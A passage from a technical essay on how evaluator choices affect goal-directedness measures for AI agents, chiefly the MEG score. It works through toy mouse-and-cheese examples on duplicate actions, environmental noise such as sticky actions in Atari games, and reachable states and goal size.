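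Research on brain-computer interfaces has used the one-decision formula for much longer. These devices let people with severe paralysis select letters or symbols through their brain signals. *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication* (Thompson, Blain-Moraes and Huggins, 2013) describes a standard measure, the information transfer rate, which is one-decision MEG in bits divided by the time per selection. Researchers want this rate to rise with the number of options. *A Comparison of Two Spelling Brain-Computer Interfaces* compares a device with 36 symbols to one with 64, and treats the larger as the better performer if accuracy and speed are equal. At 80 per cent accuracy, the formula gives 3.4 bits per selection for 36 symbols and 4.1 for 64.

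That is sensible for a speller, since the user communicates more with each selection. In a test of goal-directedness, the observer learns more from each choice, but the mouse may be no more motivated to reach the cheese than before. Fixed accuracy is an idealisation even for brain-computer interfaces. *Motor Training Using Mental Workload (MWL) With an Assistive Soft Exoskeleton System* notes that adding classes can raise the rate but lowers accuracy. The formula also gives a positive rate for accuracy below chance. *Effect of Distracting Background Speech in an Auditory Brain–Computer Interface*, which used four options, therefore set the rate to zero whenever accuracy was 25 per cent or lower.

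### Several buttons that do the same thing

The junction has sixteen different places to go, but an evaluator can also enlarge the set of actions by including several with the same effect. Suppose the mouse has two buttons, one that delivers cheese and one that does nothing, and presses the cheese button 80 per cent of the time. Its MEG is 0.19 nats.

If the evaluator adds fourteen more useless buttons and the mouse still gets cheese 80 per cent of the time, c falls from 1/2 to 1/16 and MEG rises to 1.73. This is the same score as at the junction, although the mouse can still bring about only the same two outcomes.

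Adding cheese buttons lowers the score at first. With two cheese buttons and one useless button, MEG is 0.04 nats. With four cheese buttons it is zero, because a mouse pressing buttons at random would also get cheese 80 per cent of the time. With fifteen, MEG rises to 0.11, but only because the mouse gets cheese less often than it would by pressing at random.

Copying both buttons equally leaves c, and therefore MEG, unchanged, but lowers the score divided by ln A. With eight buttons of each kind, the ceiling ln A is 2.77 nats, although even a perfect mouse can score only 0.69, and the divided score drops from 0.28 to 0.07. An evaluator who wants to normalize the score should instead divide by −ln c, which is what a perfect mouse scores. This corrects for equal copies but not for extra useless buttons.

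These figures again assume a constant success rate, but the success rate of a soft-optimal mouse with a constant β would fall to 21 per cent with fifteen useless buttons, just as it does with fifteen wrong arms. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that the soft-optimal choice rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality, obeys a principle called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The principle requires the ratio between the probabilities of any two options to stay the same whatever else is available. Adding a copy of an option therefore lowers the probability of every other option, just as adding a new option would.

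People don't choose as the Boltzmann model predicts when some of their options are similar. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) reports an online study in which participants picked a route around an obstacle. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. Another group saw the same left-hand route and three similar ones on the right. The Boltzmann model predicts that 23 per cent of this group would go left, but 41 per cent did. The paper's own model gives less weight to routes that resemble others, and its prediction of 47.5 per cent was statistically compatible with the result. The second group had only 37 people, so the exact effect of the extra routes is uncertain, but the Boltzmann prediction was clearly too low.

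Some artificial systems behave differently when their list of actions contains copies. Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that earned a bonus for keeping their choice of action random. Each agent started in the bottom right corner of a four-room grid with the goal in the top left, and the action "Right" appeared n times in its list of actions. As n increased, agents trained by a standard method stopped reaching the goal and stayed near the start. Duplicate actions can therefore change what a system learns to do, as well as how an evaluator scores it.

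Baram and colleagues addressed this by rewarding randomness in the next state instead of in the action. In a deterministic environment, this amounts to merging all the actions that lead from a given state to the same next state. Their agents then reached the goal. An evaluator could merge actions in the same way before calculating MEG, which would reduce the sixteen buttons to two and return the score to 0.19 nats.

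The junction's fifteen wrong arms should not be merged, however, because they lead to fifteen different places, so the score there is still 1.73. If the evaluator merged them because none contains cheese, the mouse would score 0.19 there too, but that score would no longer reflect how seldom a random mouse would find the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that describing decisions more finely or coarsely may change MEG. As part of that description, the evaluator has to decide which actions count as different.

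### Copies when there are several moves

When the agent makes more than one move, copies also affect which states the soft-optimal policy prefers. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (Knies, Lorca and Melo, 2020) contains a simple example in which drivers choose among three equally good routes, two of which share their first road and split later. A standard logit model, which is the Boltzmann rule applied to routes, gives each route a probability of one third, so two thirds of drivers take the shared road even though it is no better than the alternative. Knies and colleagues consider it more sensible for half the drivers to take the shared road, with a quarter on each of its two routes.

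In models of this kind, a place becomes more valuable whenever it gains another exit, even a poor one. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit With Choice Aversion*, show that someone who chooses this way always prefers a longer menu. They add a parameter for how much a person dislikes large menus, which Knies and colleagues turn into a penalty on each junction:

V = ln Σ exp(V(a)) − κ ln n

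where V(a) is the value of leaving by exit a, n is the number of exits, and κ sets the size of the penalty. At κ = 0 this is the standard model. At κ = 1, an exit of average value adds nothing, and the three-route network gives the even split. When Knies and colleagues estimated κ from GPS records of real journeys, they found support for a penalty.

The penalty wouldn't remove the bias from MEG. MacDermott and colleagues define MEG so that every state at a given step offers the same number of actions, so the penalty is the same in each of those states. The bias comes from the share of actions that are good. Suppose the mouse first chooses between two rooms with nine buttons each. One button in the left room delivers cheese, and eight in the right room do. A mouse that knows which buttons work can get cheese in either room and has no reason to prefer one. Yet as β increases, the soft-optimal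 policy's probability of entering the right room approaches 8/9.

This cancels out in the total score. A mouse that always goes left and presses the one good button scores −1.50 nats for its first move and 2.20 for its second. A mouse that always goes right and presses a good button scores 0.58 and 0.12. Both total 0.69 because the two mice have the same expected utility. But an evaluator who broke the score down by move to see when each mouse began to pursue the cheese would find a large difference that comes entirely from the number of buttons.

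*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route-choice models, recommends that researchers state which similarities between options their model represents and how they would distinguish it from a model that treats the options as independent. This advice would also suit anyone who calculates MEG over a list of overlapping actions.

### Longer tests

MEG is summed over decisions, so long tests can produce very large scores. MacDermott and colleagues report 37.8 nats for an optimal policy in CliffWorld, a small grid where an agent must reach a goal square without stepping off a cliff. With four possible moves, each decision can contribute at most 1.39 nats, so a score that high requires at least 28 decisions. The 37.8 nats cannot be meaningfully compared with the 0.69 nats of a perfect mouse in the corridor.

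Longer tests don't always raise the score, because the effect depends on when the system gets its reward. Suppose the mouse walks through a maze with a series of forks, each with two branches, and can't turn back. At each fork it takes the correct branch 80 per cent of the time. In one version, there is a piece of cheese after every correct turn, and the mouse's turns at different forks are independent. In the other, there is a single piece at the end, which the mouse gets only if every turn was correct. In a deterministic maze like this, the formula with c still works for the single piece, where c is the share of all possible sequences of turns that reach it.

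| Forks | Chance of getting every turn right | MEG, cheese at every fork | MEG, cheese only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 41% | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 11% | 1.93 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 1.2% | 3.85 | 0.10 |

With cheese at every fork, dividing the score by the number of decisions gives 0.19 however many forks there are, which suits an evaluator who wants to measure accuracy per turn. With cheese only at the end, the score peaks at about 0.53 nats with six forks and then declines, and dividing by the number of decisions only makes the decline steeper. The mouse is just as accurate at each fork in the long maze as in the short one, but it reaches the cheese so rarely that its expected utility is close to a random mouse's. A test with many steps and a single reward at the end can therefore hide a fairly strong tendency to move in the right direction.

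### How the other scores respond

Orseau and colleagues' probability of an agent also rises with the number of actions, because their devices start by treating all actions as equally likely. Suppose a system takes ten steps, each in a context it hasn't met before, and each step is the only optimal one for one of four goals on the list. Averaging over error rates gives that goal a likelihood of 1/11. The four goals have equal weight and the other three fit badly, so the agent explanation as a whole gets about 1/44. The device explanation gets 1/A for each step, or 1/A¹⁰ in total. The difference between their logarithms is

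10 ln A − ln 44

which is 3.1 nats in favour of an agent with two actions and 10.1 with four. P(agent) rises from 0.96 to more than 0.9999.

Adding actions can even switch the result from device to agent, and the new actions could be buttons that do nothing and that the system never presses. Suppose the system walks straight ahead for ten steps in the same context, and straight ahead is again the only optimal move for one of the four goals. Orseau and colleagues have the device learn from repetition, so with two actions its likelihood is 1/11, and P(agent) is 0.2. With four actions, the device takes longer to learn that the system always does the same thing, so its likelihood falls to 1/286 and P(agent) rises to 0.87.

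The Xu–Rivera ratio is the share of reward functions for which a policy is optimal, multiplied by the number of policies. With A actions and S states, there are Aˢ policies. Xu and Rivera's test environments have ten states and four actions, which gives 1,048,576 policies. Two actions would give 1,024. A policy that is optimal for one reward function in a thousand would have a ratio of about 1 with two actions and about 1,000 with four. This comparison holds the share fixed, but the average share shrinks as the number of policies grows, because the average ratio is always 1.

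Copies of actions can still raise the ratio for a particular behaviour. In the two-room example, where the system can stay or switch at each step, settling in one room has a ratio of 2. If the evaluator provides fifteen switch buttons and one stay button in each room, and rewards still depend only on the room, the ratio for the same behaviour rises to 8.5. This is because a random policy now rarely stays in a room, so a system that settles in one looks more unusual. With equal numbers of both buttons, the ratio remains 2.

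The formula for action accuracy does not include the number of actions. A mouse that is right 80 per cent of the time scores 80 per cent in both the corridor and the junction, but the chance floor falls from 50 per cent in the corridor to 6.25 per cent at the junction. The Jensen-Shannon divergence behaves similarly. It stays at 0.07 nats for this mouse if its errors are evenly spread, while the divergence of a random mouse rises from 0.22 with two actions to 0.38 with four and 0.57 with sixteen.

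Adding copies of a good action can make accuracy badly misleading. A mouse that presses buttons at random is 94 per cent accurate if fifteen buttons give cheese and one doesn't. Thompson and colleagues object to using accuracy to compare brain-computer interfaces because the accuracy expected by chance depends on the number of options. They mention spellers with 4, 36 and 72 options, for which chance accuracy is 25, 2.8 and 1.4 per cent. Of the 72 articles they reviewed, 38 reported only accuracy.

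## What does randomness in the environment do to the score?

In the examples so far, the mouse always went where it chose to go, and the only randomness was in its choices. But real floors can be slippery and software commands sometimes fail, so randomness in the environment can look like randomness in the policy.

Suppose three mice each get the cheese on 65 per cent of their trips through the corridor. When a mouse slips, it is equally likely to reach either end, whichever direction it chose. The first mouse never slips and chooses the correct direction 65 per cent of the time. The second slips on half its trips and chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time. The third slips on 70 per cent of its trips and always chooses correctly. Their MEG scores, calculated from their choices, are 0.05, 0.19 and 0.69 nats, but an evaluator who sees only how often they get the cheese can't tell them apart.

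### Kinds of noise

In *STORI*, Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025) sort environmental randomness into types and build versions of Atari video games with each type. Researchers often use Atari games to test systems that learn from reward.

| Type | What happens | Atari example | Mouse example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The executed action may differ from the chosen one | The game sometimes repeats the previous action | A slippery floor |
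| 2.1 | Random events occur whatever the system does | In Breakout, the ball sometimes bounces off a block without destroying it | The cheese sometimes falls through a trapdoor |
| 2.2 | The rules change over time | The game gets harder at higher levels | The floor gets more slippery during the day |
| 3.1 | The system must work out the state from raw observations | Positions have to be read off the screen | The mouse sees a picture of the corridor |
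| 3.2 | Part of the state is hidden | Part of the screen is blacked out | The mouse has a cold and can't smell the cheese |

A Type 0 environment has no randomness. A Type 3.1 environment isn't random in the ordinary sense, because all the information is available, but it affects a system that can't extract that information much as randomness would.

For type 1, Barsainyan and colleagues write the chance of reaching state s′ after choosing action a as

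P(s′ | s, a) = Σ C(ã | a) P(s′ | s, ã)

where ã is the executed action and C(ã | a) is the probability that choosing a leads to ã. The result is another ordinary Markov decision process, in which the transitions have absorbed the noise, as *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Noise in the observations is harder to deal with, because the system's latest observation no longer tells it everything that matters about the state.

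*Sticky actions* are a special case of type 1. With some fixed probability, the environment repeats the previous action instead of executing the new one. The outcome therefore depends on the previous action too, so an evaluator calculating MEG has to include that action in the state description.

The same kind of noise can lower scores much more in one environment than in another. Barsainyan and colleagues trained two learning systems, DreamerV3 and STORM, in noisy versions of four games. In Breakout, random bounces cut performance to 15 per cent of its usual level. Noise did less harm in Boxing, which they attribute to its larger set of actions, many of them similar, and to the player's chance to retreat and recover. The systems were learning to maximise the game score throughout, so the drop in Breakout doesn't show that they had become less directed towards that goal.

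### Chosen and executed actions

The second mouse chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time and slips on half its trips. It reaches the cheese 75 per cent of the time when it chooses to go towards it, and 25 per cent of the time when it chooses to go away from it. With rewards of +1 and −1, the two choices are worth 0.5 and −0.5, half their values on a dry floor. The mouse's expected utility also halves, from 0.6 to 0.3, and its success rate falls from 80 to 65 per cent.

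The mouse's MEG stays at 0.19 nats. Halving the values has the same effect as halving the rewards, so β doubles from ln 2 to ln 4 to compensate, and the best prediction is still that the mouse chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time.

The score changes if the evaluator records the direction the mouse actually went and treats it as a choice made on a dry floor. This direction is correct 65 per cent of the time, which gives a MEG of 0.05 nats. The other scores also depend on where the evaluator records the action.

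| Score | Dry floor | Slippery floor, chosen direction | Slippery floor, actual direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEG (nats) | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Action accuracy | 80% | 80% | 65% |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (lower is better) | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Regret (lower is better) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Rescaled return | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Intention quotient | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.65 |

The middle column describes the mouse better, because the mouse doesn't choose to slip. Regret is lower in that column because slipping would reduce even a perfect mouse's score, so this mouse has less to lose.

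MEG's independence of noise has an odd consequence. If the mouse's choice affected only one trip in a hundred, it would get the cheese 50.3 per cent of the time, and its MEG would still be 0.19, with a β of about 69. If its choice never had any effect, its MEG would be zero. (Empowerment, a measure of how much information a system's actions can carry about what happens next, falls smoothly to zero instead.)

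This jump can mislead evaluators who estimate the transitions from trial runs. Suppose the outcome is a coin toss, and an evaluator who tries each choice 100 times gets the cheese 52 times after choosing to go towards it and 49 times after choosing to go away. The choices appear to be worth 0.04 and −0.02. With a β of 23, this difference predicts the mouse's choices as well as the real difference did, so MEG comes out at 0.19 instead of zero. Before reporting a score, the evaluator should check that the estimated difference between the actions is larger than chance would produce.

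Mixing up chosen and executed actions has caused problems in practice. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a game-playing agent, part of which learns by predicting which action the agent took. With sticky actions switched on, the recorded action sometimes differed from the one the game executed. Average scores fell slightly, which the paper attributes to the wrong labels. In *AtariBench*, Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026) keep both records when they test vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. If a model's answer isn't a valid action, their software does nothing for that turn but saves the original answer for later analysis.

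Noisy observations cause a similar problem. Suppose a mouse always goes where it smells cheese, but the smell comes from the wrong end 20 per cent of the time. If the evaluator compares the mouse's moves with the true position of the cheese, the mouse appears to choose correctly 80 per cent of the time, and its MEG is 0.19. If the evaluator compares the moves with what the mouse smelled, the mouse does as well as any mouse with that information could, and its MEG is 0.69. The evaluator therefore needs a record of what the system observed as well as what it chose.

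### Noise over several moves

Changing β compensates for noise only if the noise shrinks all the differences in value by the same factor, because the same β applies to every state and every step. Suppose the floor is slippery only when the cheese is on the left, and the mouse still chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time on both sides. A β that fits the mouse's choices on the left is then too large for the right, and the best compromise gives a MEG of 0.18 instead of 0.19.

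The problem gets worse when moves depend on each other. Take the maze of forks with a single piece of cheese at the end, and suppose that half the time a coin toss decides which branch the mouse takes. Without this noise, an otherwise perfect mouse that takes one wrong turn gets no cheese. When the coin toss is added, choosing correctly at the last fork raises the chance of cheese from 0.25 to 0.75. At the first of ten forks, choosing correctly raises the chance by only 0.04, because even a perfect mouse would probably be sent the wrong way later. A β large enough to compensate at the first fork would be far too large at the last.

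The table gives MEG for a mouse that chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time at every fork.

| Forks | No noise | Noise, chosen turns | Noise, actual turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

In a long maze, noise hides much of the mouse's goal-directedness even if the evaluator records the mouse's choices correctly. If there is cheese at every fork instead, each turn is a separate decision. Doubling β then compensates for the noise, and the score for ten forks is 1.93 nats with or without noise.

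Noise can also change which action is best, which matters for every score that compares a system with the optimal policy. The shortest path along a cliff edge may be the best one on a dry floor but a terrible one on a slippery floor. Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez (2021) prove in *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* that if every action has the same chance of sending the system to a completely random state, the optimal policy is the same as without noise but with a lower discount factor. The discount factor is the number a reward is multiplied by for each step of delay. If the chance is one in ten, a discount factor of 0.99 becomes 0.891, so rewards more than about ten steps away matter much less. An evaluator who overlooked this noise could mark a system down for short-sightedness that was optimal.

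Some noise does not change the optimal policy. *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (2022) proves this for mazes in which every move has the same chance of leaving the system where it was. The noise does make the system take longer to reach the goal.

Noise can change the action accuracy that random moves would achieve. Bilaï Biloa and Pierre-Louis (2026), in *Optimal Navigation in Stochastic and Disordered Gridworlds*, calculate the fastest way to steer a randomly drifting particle across a grid. When steering is strong, two of the four directions are about equally good from most squares, so random moves would be right about half the time. When drift dominates, usually only one direction is best, so random moves would be right about a quarter of the time. The second-best direction may be almost as fast, but choosing it still lowers action accuracy.

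Bilaï Biloa and Pierre-Louis also add traps that hold the particle back. A single trap changes the optimal policy only nearby when steering is strong, but across the whole grid when steering is weak. An evaluator who left one trap off the map of a very noisy environment could therefore mark correct moves as wrong even far from that trap.

### Random transitions

Xu and Rivera found that noise seems to remove the difference between goal-directed and random policies entirely. Their ratio measures how much more often a policy is optimal for random rewards than it would be picked at random. In one test, they randomized the transition probabilities for every state and action, drew 10,000 random reward functions, and computed the optimal policy for each. The optimal policies looked almost evenly spread, and the most common one occurred between one and three times. Making the rewards sparser didn't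 change this, and it was harder to train a classifier to tell optimal policies from random ones.

If optimal policies were evenly spread, every policy would have a ratio of about 1, and no behaviour could count as goal-directed on this score. But the number of times the most common policy occurs is weak evidence of an even spread. If these environments had ten states and four actions, like the ones in the paper's main experiments, there would be about a million possible policies. If all were equally likely, 10,000 draws would contain about 48 matching pairs, and the most common policy would normally occur twice.

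Now suppose there is a moderate bias, so that in each state one action has a 40 per cent chance of being optimal and the other three have 20 per cent each. The most favoured policy is 110 times as likely as under random choice, but it would occur only about once in 10,000 draws. The most common policy in the sample would usually occur three times, within the range that Xu and Rivera found. A classifier given the favoured actions could still tell optimal policies from random ones 70 per cent of the time. Counting all pairs of matching policies would be a much better test, as there should be about 148 with this bias and 48 without it.

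If even the most common policy occurred only once, that would suggest a larger environment, because 10,000 draws from a million policies would almost certainly include a repeat. Repeats are rarer in a larger environment, which makes the test even weaker. The difficulty of training a classifier is more direct evidence, but it may only mean that the classifier had the wrong features.

Noise is probably not the whole explanation, since Xu and Rivera found a similar, slightly weaker result in environments with random connections and no noise. Choosing the connections at random also removes the best clue from their main experiments, which was whether a policy used the option of staying put.

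In the two-room example, noise changes the ratio only if it affects some actions more than others. If half the time a coin toss decides which room the system ends up in, the optimal policy is still to head for the better room and stay there, so settling in one room still has a ratio of 2. But if each room also has a third button that always picks a room by coin toss, pressing it is never the best choice, so every policy that uses it has a ratio of 0, and the ratio for settling in one room rises to 4.5.

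### Memorised action sequences

An environment with no randomness causes the opposite error, because a system can do well by repeating a fixed sequence of actions without looking at anything. Suppose a mouse goes through ten corridors in a row, each with cheese on the left or right, and the order of sides is the same on every run. A mouse that smells where the cheese is and a mouse that has memorised the order are both always right and have the highest possible MEG, 6.93 nats.

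A little noise gives the two mice different scores. Suppose each mouse slips on a quarter of its moves and stays in the same corridor for another try. The mouse that smells the cheese still chooses correctly every time. The other mouse moves on to the next entry in its list even when it slips, so after the first slip its list is always at least one corridor ahead of its position, and it chooses correctly only about half the time. Over ten moves, it is right 69 per cent of the time on average, and its MEG drops to 0.73 nats.

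Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that the original Atari console had no source of randomness, so in the standard research version of its games the same actions always led to the same result. To show how much this mattered, they tested an algorithm called the Brute, which records every sequence of actions it has tried and mostly repeats the best one so far. In an earlier evaluation, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

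Machado and colleagues then introduced sticky actions, which give each step a 25 per cent chance of repeating the previous action. The table compares the Brute with DQN, a well-known learning system that chooses its actions based on the screen image.

| Game | Brute, no noise | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no noise | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
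| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

An evaluator would have ranked the Brute above DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders without noise, but DQN was far ahead on both with sticky actions. This shows that the Brute's success depended on nothing unexpected happening. The Brute may still have had a goal, since it searched for high scores and memorised actions can serve a goal. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing a system's circumstances could help separate its true goals from those that merely fit its behaviour in one setting, and sticky actions are a mild way of doing this.

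Other kinds of noise work less well than sticky actions. Some researchers had started each game with a random number of moves that did nothing. Machado and colleagues point out that this has no effect in Freeway, and that methods like the Brute still do well because the rest of the game is predictable. Replacing some actions with random ones prevents memorisation, but it can push a careful player off a ledge. With sticky actions, a player can often avoid this by stopping a little early.

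Sticky actions don't necessarily change which of two learning systems looks better. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software framework for such experiments, reports that sticky actions usually lowered scores but Rainbow still did better than DQN.

Practice on sticky actions is still divided. The Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, in its Atari documentation, gives a default rate of 25 per cent because this was the highest rate at which human players noticed no delay. It strongly encourages researchers to use that rate and to report the setting. But the Farama Foundation's *Environments* page lists two current versions of each game, one with sticky actions and one without, and describes the version without them as the most popular. EnvPool, another software library, leaves them off by default.

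*Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) and *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) both study learning systems with sticky actions, each across 57 games. Fu and colleagues turned sticky actions off to remove randomness when they tested vision-language models. Those models choose up to ten actions at a time, which can cover a full second of play, but in the game Assault an enemy shot can appear and hit the player within 0.2 seconds. When given the whole history of the game in their prompts, the models often fell into loops, repeating earlier sequences of actions whatever the screen showed. Without sticky actions, a loop that has scored once will score again whenever the game returns to the same state, so a good score alone wouldn't show that the model was responding to the game.

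## How do reachable states and the size of the goal change the score?

Noise affects how reliably an action takes the mouse to a given place. The evaluator also decides which places the mouse can reach and how many of them count as success. These decisions can change a score by several nats, even for a mouse that never makes a mistake.

### The size of the goal

Suppose the mouse is at the sixteen-armed junction, g of the arms contain cheese, and reaching any piece counts as success. A random mouse finds cheese with probability g/16, so a perfect mouse has a MEG of ln(16/g). With N equally accessible outcomes instead of sixteen, the score is ln(N/g).

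| Arms with cheese | Random mouse's success | MEG, perfect mouse | MEG, mouse that succeeds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25% | 2.77 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 25% | 1.39 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 75% | 0.29 | 0.01 |

As with the buttons, only the share of outcomes that count as successes matters. An evaluator could therefore add arms and cheese in proportion without inflating the score, as long as the mouse's success rate stays the same.

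A goal can be small because the evaluator puts out only one piece of cheese, or because the mouse likes only one of the eight pieces available. *Measuring coherence and goal directedness in RL policies*, an online report of experiments on simple learned policies, treats the sparseness of the rewards that a policy does well on as part of goal-directedness. That makes sense when the mouse is fussy, but an evaluator shouldn't conclude that a mouse is fussy just because cheese was scarce.

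The idea of scoring success by how small a target the system hit is older than MEG. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called it optimization power in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The observer ranks the possible outcomes by the system's preferences and finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one it achieved. Optimization power is the negative base-2 logarithm of that fraction. A mouse that finds cheese at the junction has 4 bits if one arm has cheese, 2 bits if four do and 1 bit if eight do. These are the perfect mouse's MEG scores converted to bits.

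Optimization power and MEG differ for mice that sometimes miss the cheese. A miss gets 0 bits of optimization power, because every outcome is at least as good. With one piece of cheese, the mouse that succeeds 80 per cent of the time averages 3.2 bits of optimization power, while its MEG is 2.5 bits. A random mouse averages 0.25 bits of optimization power instead of zero, so an evaluator would need to subtract this chance score. But optimization power distinguishes seeking the cheese from avoiding it, which MEG doesn't, because a mouse that always avoids the cheese gets 0 bits.

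### Which outcomes to count

Yudkowsky notes that his definition needs a measure over the space of outcomes. For a finite number of outcomes this can be a simple count, but a count can disagree with what a random system would do. Suppose one door leads straight to room A and another leads to a second pair of doors, one into room B and one into room C. There are three rooms, so reaching the preferred one is worth ln 3, or 1.10 nats, whichever it is. But a mouse choosing doors at random ends up in A half the time and in B or C a quarter of the time each. MEG uses these probabilities, so a perfect mouse scores 0.69 nats if it wants to be in A and 1.39 if it wants to be in B. (MEG needs the same number of decisions on every route, so the mouse in A gets a second choice that makes no difference.)

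Yudkowsky also describes a version that compares a plan's expected utility with that of all possible plans, which is closer to what MEG does. Neither way of counting is obviously right. If the evaluator merges B and C on the map because they look alike, the count of outcomes drops from three to two, even though the environment hasn't changed. This lack of a neutral count fits Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, but evaluators who state how they counted can at least reproduce each other's numbers.

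For a perfect system, both MEG and the measure in Yudkowsky's essay mostly reflect the size of the problem space. One commenter on the essay made this complaint about Yudkowsky's measure in general, which is too strong, because a mouse that moves at random still scores close to zero in a large space.

Another commenter imagined two landscapes of equal size, one with a single hill and one with many. A climber that always goes uphill will reach the top of the first but will probably get stuck on a minor hill in the second. If the highest point is equally rare in both landscapes, reaching it counts as the same optimization power in either. Yudkowsky replied that he was measuring how improbable the result was, and that the difficulty of searching a landscape depends on the searcher. In an evaluation, then, a trail of crumbs leading to the cheese may raise a mouse's score considerably without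 changing N or g.

### States that nobody reaches

Another commenter asked what happens if the environment makes some desirable outcomes impossible. Suppose there are sixteen places on the map, four of them sealed off, and the mouse goes to the best of the twelve it can reach. Its optimization power is 3.6 bits if we count only those twelve. If we count all sixteen, the score rises to 4 bits if the sealed places are all worse than the one the mouse chose, but falls to 1.7 bits if they are all better, because four unattainable outcomes then rank above its choice.

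MEG avoids this problem because unreachable states add nothing to the score: neither the system nor the random policy ever gets to them.

Xu and Rivera's ratio doesn't have this protection, because it covers what a policy would do in every state, including states the system never enters. In the two-room example, a mouse that settles in one room has a ratio of 2. Suppose the evaluator's model also includes a second, identical pair of rooms with no way in. The ratio is then 4 if the mouse's policy would settle there too, but 0 if it would switch back and forth there forever, even though the evaluator sees the same behaviour in both cases.

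Reachable states without cheese inflate MEG only if they make a random mouse less likely to find the cheese. Suppose the mouse must take the correct branch at two forks to find the cheese. A perfect mouse scores 1.39 nats. If the evaluator adds two more forks before the cheese, so that only one of sixteen end rooms has it, the score doubles to 2.77. If the two extra forks come after the mouse has eaten the cheese, there are still sixteen end rooms, but the score stays at 1.39 because the later turns don't affect success.

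The score also depends on which states a system visits. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two nearly identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores if different first actions lead them to spend their time in different regions. Suppose a building has two wings with ten forks each. The east wing has cheese at every correct turn and the west wing has none. Two mice follow the same rule at every fork, which in the east wing always leads to cheese, but one enters the east wing and the other the west. The first scores 7.62 nats, the maximum for eleven two-way decisions. The second scores 0.69, all of it from reliably choosing the wrong wing. An evaluator who started both mice in the east wing would give them equal scores.

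### More time to find the goal

Reachability also depends on how long the test lasts. Suppose the mouse can return to the centre of the junction and try another arm, and succeeds if it finds the single piece of cheese on any attempt. A random mouse succeeds 6 per cent of the time with one attempt, 48 per cent with ten and 96 per cent with fifty. A perfect mouse's MEG therefore falls from 2.77 nats to 0.74 and then 0.04, even if it goes straight to the cheese on its first attempt. If the cheese is worth less after each failed attempt, finding it early affects the score again.

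*Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*, an essay AI safety researchers posted for comment, proposes a correction for easy goals. For each environment and starting point, it records whether the system reaches the goal and subtracts the goal's "triviality", a measure of how easily a random policy gets there. The essay bases triviality on the time a random policy needs before a chosen share of its probability is on goal states. It doesn't use the probability that a random policy ever reaches the goal, because in many small environments this is close to one for every goal.

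The essay leaves open what that share should be and how to turn the time into a number to subtract. A commenter objected that this was typical of its formulas, and argued that if several formulas fit the same intuition but give different answers, at least one must be wrong. For example, the commenter showed that adding a constant to every value changes another of the essay's measures, even though the goal stays the same. MEG passes this test, but its scores still depend on the time limit, so passing isn't enough to make scores comparable.

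### Two routes to the same place

When the evaluator doesn't know the goal, the states also determine which goals the evaluator can attribute to the system. Suppose the mouse takes two steps, each left or right, and the four possible routes lead to four different rooms. The evaluator considers every utility function over the final room. A mouse that always takes the same route gets the maximum score, 1.39 nats, whichever route it takes, because some utility function favours only the room where that route ends.

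Now suppose the mouse walks along a line, so that "left, right" and "right, left" both bring it back to where it started. A mouse that always goes left and then right is as predictable as before, but its score drops to 0.69 nats. Any utility function over final positions gives both routes the same value, so the best prediction gives each a probability of one half. A mouse that goes left twice still scores 1.39 nats.

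In a deterministic environment where the utility depends only on the final state, the best score over all utility functions is

MEG = Σ P(e) ln[P(e)/R(e)]

Here P(e) is the probability that the system ends in state e, and R(e) is the probability that a random policy does. The mouse that returns to the start has P = 1 and R = 1/2 for that state, so its score is ln 2. The formula measures how unusual the system's final states are, so the route to a given final state doesn't affect the score.

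The effect grows with the length of the walk. After ten steps along a line, 252 of the 1,024 possible routes end at the starting point and only one ends at the far left. A mouse that paces back and forth scores 1.40 nats, while one that always moves left scores 6.93. In a branching maze where routes never meet, both would score 6.93. An environment with many converging routes therefore hides predictable behaviour when it ends in a place that many routes reach.

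The evaluator can raise the pacing mouse's score by letting utility depend on every position the mouse visits. A utility function that rewards only the starting point and the square to its left makes pacing the single best route, and the score rises to 6.93. The evaluator still can't tell from the score whether the mouse wants to pace or just does so out of habit.

The score also depends on how finely the evaluator describes the outcome. Suppose that at the junction the mouse finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time and otherwise always enters the same wrong arm. It scores 1.73 nats if the target is whether it got the cheese, but 2.27 nats if the target is which arm it entered, because some utility function can rank that wrong arm second best. A finer description either raises the score or leaves it unchanged.

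### Paying for the choice of goal

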